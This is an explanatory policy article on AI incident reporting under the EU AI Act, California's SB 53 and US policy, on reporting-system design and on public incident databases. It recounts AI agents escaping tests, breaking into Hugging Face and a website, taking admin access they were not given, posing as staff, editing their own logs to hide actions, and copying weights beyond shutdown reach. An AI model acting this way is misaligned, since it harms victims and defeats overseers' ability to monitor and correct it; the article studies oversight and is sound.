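A separate dispute is whether the AI Act covered the agents at all. MLex (2026) reports that the Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models not yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act doesn't specify what happens when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

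The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, similarly excludes models that a company uses only for research before release. A developer could therefore argue that its unreleased model was not a general-purpose AI model under the Act.

This argument would work better for OpenAI's internal research model, which both exceptions might cover, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The text could therefore lead to the strange result that the duty to report a single attack depends on which agents had done what.

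OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway, but this does not show that it had to or believed it had to. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company can notify the AI Office as a precaution.

### What if nobody outside the company is affected?

Suppose an agent takes over one of its developer's internal servers and edits the logs to hide it. Staff discover this the next morning, before the agent has reached any other company or copied any weights. Under the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, this is a control incident, because the guidance's definition doesn't require an outside victim. The table applies the legal definitions to this invented case and to the break-in.

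| Clause | Hugging Face break-in | Agent hides its takeover of an internal server |
|---|---|---|
| **State laws** | | |
| Access to weights, causing death or injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No | No |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | No | No |
| Deception showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable, but California decided the law did not apply | Deception is clear, but the higher risk is arguable |
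| **EU AI Act** | | |
| Death or serious harm to health | No | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No | No |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights law | Possibly, if it involved personal data | Unlikely |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable | Unlikely |
| **EU Code of Practice** | | |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | Possibly |

The state laws fit the hypothetical case slightly better than the real one, even though the real one had a victim. Their fourth clause depends on whether a model has deceived its developer, so it may cover an agent that secretly edits a log but not one that openly attacks a stranger.

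The EU's rules, by contrast, tend to give priority to the case with the outside victim. But if the agent in the invented case had also copied the model's weights to a machine outside the company, the Code would give the developer five days to report it. California's clause on weights would still require a report only if there were a death or an injury. Many safety researchers would find the copying more alarming than the break-in at Hugging Face, because the developer might no longer be able to shut the model down.

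### What has the European Commission done?

In October 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

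On December 6, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a Commission spokesperson who said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This contradicts two earlier reports, at least if "investigation" means a formal proceeding. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as "investigating" the two companies, and Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that the AI Office had opened an investigation. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings to begin in December or January.

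If the Commission does open a case, it may be about risk assessment rather than late reporting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, according to the spokesperson, the Commission has asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A case on that basis would avoid the dispute over the definition of a serious incident but not the one over the research exemption.

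The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can now require corrective measures, impose fines and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. The break-in happened a few weeks before enforcement began, when the duty to report already existed.

### The federal position in the United States

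No federal law imposes a general duty on AI developers to report dangerous behavior by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes more general laws that could apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of their personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its products are.

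These laws protect investors, consumers and people whose data has leaked, so they miss much of what matters for advanced AI. After the July break-in, any duty to notify individuals would have fallen mainly on Hugging Face, the company breached. The rule for public companies depends on an incident's financial importance, so it can miss an alarming incident that costs little. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that discovers disturbing behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it. A bill before Congress would require reports of behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight.

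The White House went further in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications. Hoefer reports that its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Days later it asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

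The task force's demand is not a law, and almost two months later Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Much will depend on which events count as incidents under Michael's process. The task force is looking at a broad range of events, including jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The October guidance defines incidents more narrowly and provides channels for reporting them to NIST, NSA and CISA, but it is voluntary.

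California's SB 53 could make otherwise voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that opt into it. The law allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead of the state's. If it fails to follow the federal standard, it violates California law.

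### What reports have companies filed?

OpenAI's notice to the AI Office appears to be the only publicly known filing under any of these laws, and lawyers disagree about whether the law required it. Anthropic told the US government about the visa applications, but no reporting law required it to.

California may have received other reports. Both developers and members of the public can file them, so a victim such as Hugging Face could have sent one. But SB 53 exempts developers' reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services can share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. It must also produce an anonymised summary every year, starting in January 2027. The first summary may contain very little, because only a few companies train models this large and the threshold for reporting is high.

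*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. So far the evidence has come from sources other than SB 53. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, breached organisations and government testers.

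California's strongest response to the break-in was a lawsuit, which did not depend on its reporting law either. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). If the case proceeds, the state can seek internal documents and question witnesses under oath, and could learn much more than it would have from the short and plain statement in an SB 53 report.

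## Should near misses be reported, and should reports be confidential?

In October 2026 a testing company called Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, the agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. They tried to break into the site and posed as Epoch's staff. Trajectory Labs moved them to a copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice returned to the real one. Nobody was harmed and no law required a report, yet both organisations published detailed accounts.

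This was probably a control incident under the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, but it would be a near miss under definitions based on harm. The dispute over what companies should have to report is mostly about harmless events like this one.

### Five design choices

Anyone who sets up a reporting system has to make at least five decisions.

| Decision | Reason for the first option | Reason for the second option |
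|---|---|---|
| Mandatory or voluntary? | A company cannot keep a serious event to itself | People can report problems that no rule anticipated |
| To a regulator or a neutral body? | A regulator can order changes and impose fines | Reporters have less to fear, so they admit more |
| Only realised harm, or near misses too? | There are few reports, and each clearly matters | There is far more to learn from, before anyone is hurt |
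| Public or confidential? | Customers, victims and outside experts can use the report | Companies can include trade secrets and embarrassing details |
| One report or several stages? | Readers get one complete, checked account | Readers get a quick warning, with details to follow |

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied how nine American industries handle these decisions: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that the decisions depend heavily on what a system is for. Some systems are meant to help an industry learn from its failures, and others to hold companies responsible for harm. Few do both, because people are reluctant to report a mistake to an agency that may fine them for it.

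Reporting systems designed for accountability are usually mandatory, cover serious harm and send reports to a regulator. Those designed for learning are more often voluntary, accept near misses and send reports to someone with no power to punish. There are exceptions, including in the nuclear industry.

| System | Who reports to whom | What they report | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device reporting | Manufacturers to the US drug and device regulator | Serious reactions and malfunctions | Yes |
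| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Aviation workers to NASA, which does not regulate airlines | Hazards and incidents | No |
| Confidential Close Call Reporting System | Rail workers to NASA | Close calls | No |
| Nuclear event notification | Plant operators to the nuclear regulator | Listed events, including faults that harmed nobody | Yes |

People who want a voluntary reporting system for AI most often propose copying the one used in aviation. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator, with some exceptions, cannot use them to punish anyone. The regulator also involved the industry early in the design. Rail officials set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

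Wei and Heim are unsure whether AI would turn out more like aviation or rail. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Trade unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. A close relationship between developers and their overseer could also lead to regulatory capture, in which the overseer starts to serve the industry's interests.

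### A stricter design

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) instead proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of, say, a large cyberattack. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. The developer would have 24 hours to report an incident to a government agency, which could coordinate the emergency response, investigate the cause with access to the model, and order all relevant developers to change their safeguards.

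This definition includes many near misses, and Ortega defends it by pointing to other dangerous industries. In 2024 an American nuclear operator notified its regulator that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor would melt down. The regulator's rules list such faults, so operators do not have to estimate how close they came to disaster.

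The same approach might have produced an early warning about OpenAI's agents. If OpenAI had claimed in such a case that agents in its tests could not reach the internet, the forbidden connections that staff saw in late May would have weakened the claim. A report would have been due a day later, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, Ortega designed the proposal for publicly released models and mentions internal use as only a possible extension. Developers would also have a reason to make as few claims as possible, which Ortega suggests the agency could address by reviewing each case before release.

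A single agency would receive the reports, investigate them and impose the remedies. That makes sense when a delay of a few days could allow an attack on the electricity grid. For everyday mistakes, the experience of the nine industries suggests that developers would be less candid with an agency that had so much power over them.

### The dispute over near misses

A September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, published by the nonprofit research organisation GovAI, proposes mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Kara argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that the rest of the industry learns from them. Under the proposal, developers would also have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had done so.

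The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum calls for narrow mandatory reporting, tied to specific thresholds or types of harm, and says companies that must report should help write the definitions. It agrees that near misses and other early signs can matter for safety, but thinks voluntary channels are generally better at revealing them.

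The two sides therefore agree that somebody should collect near misses, and disagree about whether a company may keep one to itself.

The events of 2026 are a good argument for GovAI's position. The Forum's members had been under a voluntary agreement to share safety information for over a year by late May, when OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission. Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. A mandatory report in May, passed on to other developers, could have prompted that search two months earlier.

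Companies also face little outside pressure to disclose an event that nobody else saw. Neely thinks Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI were so open because each knew the other would publish. That pressure is absent when an agent takes over one of its developer's own servers, because no other organization is involved.

Reporting only the incidents that cause harm would also miss most of the available lessons. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. The ratio may differ for AI, but the many harmless escapes that researchers described over the summer suggest that near misses are common in AI too.

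The Forum's argument is partly that near misses are hard to define. A company has to judge what could have happened, and two honest companies may judge differently. Their reports would be hard to compare, and the more cautious company might look more dangerous. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if information they share voluntarily can trigger a legal duty to report. Finally, a law that requires reports does not provide the staff to act on them.

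The Forum's member companies would have to file the reports, so they have an obvious interest in keeping the duty narrow. Their demand for precise definitions is still reasonable. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited unclear rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. One manufacturer denied that a problem was related to safety and later recalled vehicles because of it. This supports the Forum's case for precision, but it also gives reason to doubt that companies will volunteer bad news.

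Independent auditors could test how well the voluntary approach works by searching a sample of several developers' logs for serious near misses and checking how many the developers had already shared. If they had shared nearly all of them, a mandate would add little. Regulators could test the definitions by giving every developer the same 50 case descriptions and asking which ones it would report. Wide disagreement would strengthen the Forum's case. A one-year trial of mandatory reporting could also show whether voluntary sharing falls.

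For now, outsiders know little about how well voluntary sharing works. The Forum says the first year of its agreement led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but its brief gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear.

### How too many reports could hide the important ones

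Suppose a small agency has six analysts who each spend 1,500 hours a year on reports, or 9,000 hours in total. An analyst needs two hours to read a report and decide whether it is important, and another 30 to follow up if it is. The table compares three rules, using invented numbers of reports.

| What companies must report | Reports a year | Important ones | Hours needed | Important ones followed up |
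|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events that caused serious harm | 40 | 20 | 680 | 20 |
| Serious harm and a fixed list of near misses | 1,500 | 150 | 7,500 | 150 |
| Any unexpected behavior | 12,000 | 200 | 30,000 | 60 |

The broadest rule brings in the largest number of important reports, but the agency follows up fewer of them than under the fixed list. Each report takes 2.5 hours on average, so the analysts review only 3,600 of the 12,000 received in a year. If the important reports are spread evenly, the analysts find 30% of them. If the analysts work in order of arrival, a report that comes in on the last day of the year waits more than two years.

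Better sorting would help. Suppose companies fill in a standard form that lets an analyst sort each report in six minutes. The analysts pass on 1,500 reports for a full reading, including 160 of the 200 important ones. Sorting takes 1,200 hours, reading 3,000 and follow-up 4,800, which uses all 9,000 hours available. The agency now does slightly better than under the fixed list, though it misses 40 important reports.

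Real report volumes could be far higher. The first stage of Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, so treating every automated flag as a near miss would overwhelm any agency. The narrowest rule produces too few reports, using less than 8% of the analysts' time and missing 130 important events that the fixed list would show them.

The best compromise seems to be a list of specific near misses that must be reported, with a voluntary channel for everything else. According to Ortega, American biology labs must similarly report any escape of an organism from containment, even if it came nowhere near making someone ill. An AI list might include three things OpenAI's agents did in 2026: reaching a network outside their permitted area, gaining administrator access that nobody gave them, and altering their own records.

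Any list of reportable events will become outdated as agents fail in new ways. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to revise what companies must report, since some events will matter less once people understand them.

### Why reports should come in stages

The Forum warns that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the root cause by then. When a full report would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first, followed by a thorough account once the event is over or when officials ask for it. The first notice in Ortega's design would cover only what led to the incident, its effects and what the company had done about it.

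Anthropic's first report in July was quick but incomplete, which supports staged reporting. OpenAI now promises to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). That is a slow way to warn a victim, though it leaves little time to prepare a full explanation.

### Candour and liability

A useful report explains what failed, who knew about it and what the company could have done differently. A plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove much the same things. For example, other developers can learn from OpenAI's account of the June 27 alert, after which the run continued, but a lawyer could also use it to argue that OpenAI was careless.

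A company that fears lawsuits may write vague reports or stop keeping records. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that such companies may deliberately document less. A badly designed duty to report could therefore leave investigators with less evidence than before. Wei and Heim also cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain each other's documents.

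### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal promise that an early and candid incident report will not be used, or not fully used, against the reporter. GovAI wants governments to try safe harbours on a small scale. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers in voluntary schemes pay a deposit, which they would get back gradually if they took part in good faith.

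The US government seems to have moved toward protecting companies that report incidents. In October, the White House task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A month later, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the news page of the software company Emergent, the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. If that account is right, the advice covers only federal agencies and would not stop a state from suing, as California has sued OpenAI, or a victim from claiming damages.

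Critics worry that a careless company could escape the consequences by reporting promptly. In comments on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes liability for severe harms as the backstop for the framework's other duties, with no blanket safe harbour.

The force of this objection depends on what the law protects. Suppose an agent deletes a client's files, and the developer reports the next day that it had known about the fault for a month. If the law protects only the report, the client can still sue and use the developer's logs, emails and testimony as evidence, but not the report. If the law also protects the developer from liability for the deletion, the client bears the loss.

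A rule that protects only the report leaves developers with most of their incentive to be careful, although the client may find it harder to work out which records to ask for. Protecting the developer from liability removes much of that incentive and could reward a company for promptly reporting a fault it should already have fixed. Either rule could exclude deliberate wrongdoing, late reports and repeated failures.

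The objection to safe harbour is weakest for near misses, because nobody was injured and so nobody loses a claim. Wei and Heim report a consensus among researchers that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment. A trial of safe harbour could therefore start with near misses, where failure would do little damage.

### Publishing without names

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise their reports and combine several into one, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. Anonymity is easy in aviation, where thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake, but the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier AI developers. A summary that described agents breaking into a large AI platform in July 2026 would identify OpenAI to most readers.

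When anonymity works, it can protect negligent developers. If one developer were responsible for four of six similar incidents, its customers would have good reason to want to know. The agency could keep developers' names confidential and reveal one only if that developer repeated a failure it had promised to fix. That would give developers a reason to make the promised fixes, but also to conceal a repeat failure.

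Secrecy also keeps warnings from people who could act on them. Arnold and Llerena point out that academics, critics and employees of rival companies helped the public understand the July break-in because the discussion was public. The Forum has so far piloted its sharing among its own members, which do not include Hugging Face. If OpenAI had used that channel in May to warn others about its agents, the warning might never have reached Hugging Face, which the agents later attacked.

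Confidentiality should cover only the parts of a report that need it. An agency could quickly publish the type of failure and how to guard against it, while withholding trade secrets and unfixed vulnerabilities.

### Separating learning from enforcement

Another way to encourage candour is to send reports to a body that cannot punish anyone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that companies report to an independent external organisation, and thinks a safety board could investigate the most significant incidents. American aviation already has such a board, the National Transportation Safety Board, which finds out why aircraft crash while a different agency writes the rules.

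Separating the recipient of reports from the regulator can also improve how the recipient behaves. Wei and Heim note that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on its own work, and that a body without regulatory duties is less tempted to do so.

The drawback of reporting to a neutral body is that it may be unable to make a dangerous company change, even if it knows more about the company than anyone else. If it has promised confidentiality, it may also be unable to tell the regulator. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reports sit in an agency with limited authority, society bears most of the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. One solution is to let the neutral body tell the regulator about the hazard without naming the reporter, except when there is imminent danger to life. Because there are so few developers, the regulator might still guess who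 made the report, so the rules would also need to bar it from using the information to impose a fine.

It is not clear who could play NASA's role for AI. The Forum already has a secure channel, but its members would be reporting to their own association, and according to its slides for a NIST workshop, it is not involved in mandatory reporting. Another candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which tests models before release. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that White House officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of their offices, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. A developer might hesitate to report to the centre without knowing who else would read the report.

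### Reports from outside the developer

Companies and individuals need different kinds of confidentiality. An engineer who reports an employer's mistake may fear losing their job, and Wei and Heim identify fear of reprisal as a main reason people stay silent. Anonymous reporting offers the most protection, but an agency cannot easily ask an unknown person for more details. In a confidential system, a few trusted officials know the reporter's name and can follow up. Companies that must report by law usually identify themselves to the agency.

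Wei and Heim also find that different people often know different things about an incident, so a system that collects reports only from developers will miss some of the information. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If users of AI behave similarly, many of their reports will go to the company that sold them an app and may never reach the developer of the underlying model.

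When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, its developer keeps no logs and sees no alerts, so the developer is in no position to report an incident. Unless the person running the model reports it, the first report will have to come from a victim or a researcher. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting that also covers agents and models that anyone can download. They point to University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

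## What do public records of AI incidents show?

Several organisations record AI incidents in public databases, without waiting for developers or regulators to release their own reports. Most entries come from news stories, so the databases are better at showing what kinds of harm occur than how often they occur.

### How the main collections work

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a report, and editors review each submission before publishing it. Most incident titles contain a word such as "reportedly" or "allegedly", because the database indexes what other people have published.

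One incident can have many reports. eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026) found 6,330 reports in the database in June but only about 1,500 incidents, so counting reports as incidents would overstate the total about fourfold. By November 16, 2026, the newest incident was number 1828. The number of incidents is probably slightly lower, since *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gave a total of 1,460 in the spring, when the numbering was close to 1,470.

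The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) compiles its records automatically from news stories. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards AI stories that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. The system merges events that match ones already in the monitor. The OECD does not check whether the stories are accurate.

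The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards on November 12, 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AIID, partly because its criteria are much broader. Its recent entries include Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs, classed as an incident, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts, classed as a hazard.

MIT's AI incident tracker uses a language model to label every AIID incident by cause, type of harm and severity, and adds no incidents of its own. MIT reports that the labels agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the study behind this claim.

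METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and covers only AI agents. By June 2026 it had 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention. METR took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. METR also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept only the most interesting, so the 44 cases do not measure how often such incidents occur.

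| Collection | How cases get in | What it counts | Latest figure (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions, reviewed by editors | Alleged harms and near harms | Numbering had reached 1828 on November 16 |
| OECD AIM | Language models sort news stories | Incidents and hazards | About 18,935 on November 12 |
| MIT tracker | A language model labels AIID incidents | The same incidents as the AIID | No total of its own |
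| METR | METR selects cases from tests, public documents and companies | Agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions | 44 on June 13 |

### What the entries are about

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026 into groups. The largest were scams and impersonation (27), political influence (25), errors in legal and other formal records (19), and robots and vehicles (18). The group covering agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse had only 11 incidents, and several of those involved criminals using AI as a tool.

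MIT's labels show a similar gap, with no more than a few percent of AIID incidents in any year happening before the AI system's release. Yet the most serious break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, where outsiders usually learn of an incident only if a company or a victim publishes it. The press-based collections therefore contain little about the control incidents that matter most for advanced AI.

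METR's 44 cases help fill this gap. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded the limits of its task and tried to conceal something. In five, its deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But it warned that companies might have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. A month later, OpenAI's agents altered entries in their own transcripts, though in small and obvious ways.

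Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that current incident monitoring is not effective at finding scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals it should not have, so they collected evidence that people had posted online. According to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, they reviewed over 180,000 transcripts shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026 and identified 698 scheming-related incidents. This kind of search can find cases that no journalist wrote about, but only if a user noticed something odd and shared it.

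### Why a rising count does not show a rising risk

News stories often present the AIID's counts as a trend. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, wrote that reports of AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. Three things determine such a count:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

An increase in any of the three raises the count. In the invented example below, a database records 100 incidents in the first year and 200 in the second, and the table lists three possible explanations.

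| | Uses | Incidents per million uses | Incidents | Share recorded | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 billion | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Year 2, if people use AI more and it is safer | 4 billion | 0.5 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Year 2, if journalists cover more incidents | 1 billion | 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Year 2, if AI is more dangerous | 1 billion | 2 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

If people use AI four times as much, incidents can double while the rate per use halves. Society would suffer twice as many incidents, but that would not mean AI systems had become less reliable. An incident database could show the same total whether or not reliability had changed.

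To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how much people use AI, which the collections don't record. It is also unclear what should count as one use, because a chatbot's answer to a single question and an agent's thousand actions on a company's servers carry very different risks.

The OECD partly adjusts for growing press attention by comparing incidents with the total volume of AI news. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a presentation on the monitor, found in January that reported incidents were rising but that their rate relative to all AI-related events was stable. According to the monitor's current page, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. But this ratio also falls when newspapers print more stories about AI companies' share prices, even if no system has become safer.

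According to OraCore, the scheming study found that incidents rose 4.9-fold over the collection period, while online discussion of scheming rose 1.7-fold. More discussion alone therefore probably doesn't explain the rise in incidents, but rapid growth in the use of agents might.

The share of incidents recorded also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in the AIID's May to July batch concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and then searched back through the local press. This preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. Some incidents in the batch date from 2023 or earlier, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025)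 notes that the AIID's figures for past years keep changing.

In November 2024, the OECD began using language models instead of older machine-learning techniques to label events. It has been relabelling earlier events in the same way, but until it finishes, comparisons of events from before and after the switch will partly reflect the change in method.

### What counts as one incident?

The AIID counts Discord's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users as one incident, just as it does a Texas student's posting of a fake nude image of a classmate. Incident 1828, in which agents run by Trajectory Labs tried to break into Epoch AI's website, covers three separate events. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether a failure that recurs, or that harms people across many deployments, should count once or many times.

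AIM has the opposite problem, because it can count one event twice. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. On November 10, 2026, AIM listed Australia's plan for an AI regulator as an incident because the plan followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a government health website in June. If AIM already had an entry for the breach, it counted that event twice.

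### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Two overlapping lists can suggest how many events neither of them contains. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many of a second catch have marks. The formula is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of events on both, and N is the estimated total.

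Suppose list A has 400 incidents, list B has 300, and 120 are on both. List A therefore contains 40% of B's incidents. If B's incidents are typical, A also contains about 40% of all incidents, so the total is about 400 / 0.4 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different incidents, so about 420 are on neither list.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on A is no more likely than any other to be on B. Press-based collections are not independent. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AIID and AIAAIC, another public collection, both draw mainly on news and trade media. Both are therefore likely to include incidents that make headlines and miss those that no journalist hears about.

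The error can be large. Suppose 2,000 incidents happen and journalists cover 500 of them. List A includes 400 of those 500 (80%) and list B includes 300 (60%). If the two sets of editors choose independently, 240 incidents are on both lists. The formula then gives 400 × 300 / 240 = 500, which is only the number of incidents journalists covered and misses the other 1,500.

Missed matches raise the estimate instead. If researchers recognised only 120 of those 240 shared incidents, because the lists had divided the stories into incidents differently, the estimate would double to 1,000. Comparing the AIID with MIT's tracker would be useless, since every incident is on both and the formula would imply that none are missing.

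No published study appears to have used this method on AI incident lists. Other fields have better estimates of how complete their records are. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim) cites a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. At least ten other systems added reports to the main one. A useful second list for AI would similarly need a source other than the news, such as a survey of users or the mandatory reports that governments are starting to receive.

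Developers could also apply the formula to their own logs. If two separately designed searches found 40 and 30 unauthorised actions, with 24 in common, the estimated total would be 50. The searches would have found 46 between them, so about four would be missing. The true total could be higher, because both searches might miss the same kind of case. For example, two monitors could both fail to flag an unauthorised action because of a model's false claim to be in a simulation.

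### How good are the records?

*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) tested whether policymakers could use AIM and the AIID to learn how AI affects American workers. AIM listed 600 US incidents between January 2023 and August 2024 as affecting workers, but 35% of these were threats that had not yet happened. The AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents by keyword. The search returned 126, of which only 57 were about labour.

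The two results are not directly comparable, because Ledford used different periods and criteria for each database. They still show that the answer depends heavily on which database a policymaker uses. Ledford also concluded that relying on news could overrepresent some industries.

Coverage is also uneven across countries. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) found that African countries, home to more than 1.5 billion people, accounted for about 1.3% of AIM's incidents and 4.2% of the AIID's between February 2020 and July 2026. Lower use of AI may explain part of the gap, but Iradukunda argues that many harms there never become public. The AIID's share may be higher because its editors scan African news sources and fact-checking services.

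Engineers may learn little even from a well-covered incident. Wei and Heim observe that public databases often lack the information people need to learn from a failure. For example, a newspaper can report that an agent deleted a company's files, but it rarely has the agent's log.

### Have the collections changed anything?

The clearest documented effect of public incident records is on reporting standards. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) designed a standard set of questions for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, so that reports from different countries would be comparable. They started with 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AIID and AIM, and kept those that appeared in at least three. After adding others that supplied essential details, they had 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The OECD plans to let the public submit incidents to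 AIM using this framework, which would make the monitor less dependent on news.

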